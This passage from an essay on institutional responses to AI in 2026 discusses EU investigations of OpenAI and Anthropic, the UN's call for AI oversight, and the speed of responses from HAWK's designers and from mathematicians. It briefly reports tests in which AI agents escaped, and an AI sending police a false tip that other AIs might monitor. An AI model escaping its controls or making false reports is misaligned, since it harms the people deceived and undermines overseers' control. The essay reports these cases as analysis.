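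Even so, the law may not fit the problem. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, a law that Europe spent five years on might not cover one of its first big cases, because it regulates products and these systems weren't on sale.

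International agreement usually takes longer still. On November 23, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That may be possible, since governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about fifteen months, from February 1991 to May 1992. But the first binding emissions limits that grew out of it didn't apply until 2008. If METR's current trend continues, AI will go from finishing a week of human work to finishing about ten weeks of it by Guterres's deadline, before anyone has started to carry out the agreement.

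### What took days and what took years

The fastest responses this year came from people who could act without anyone else's consent. HAWK's designers withdrew it in a day, and Anthropic could disconnect its own tests. Individual mathematicians could start using AI immediately, and so many did that disclosures of AI use went from rare to common in about seven months. The slow changes required many people to agree. European Union countries had to agree on a law, for example, and mathematics departments on what makes a good job candidate. The PHP case falls in between, because website owners could act independently but a very large number of them had to do so.

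AI can shorten some of these delays more easily than others. It can already find a flaw and help write the fix, and it could probably install the fix on many websites. It could also watch other AIs and report within minutes if one sent the police a false tip. It would have saved much less time on the AI Act, where most of the delay came from negotiation and from giving companies time to comply.

The quickest responses also depended on work done years earlier. HAWK was in a public competition designed to let experts attack candidates before anyone relied on them, so its designers knew what to do when an attack succeeded. The Commission could consider an investigation this winter because officials had started writing a law before most people had heard of language models. Mathematicians had published principles on credit in June, three months before the Navier-Stokes announcement, but they had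 no way to make AI companies follow them.
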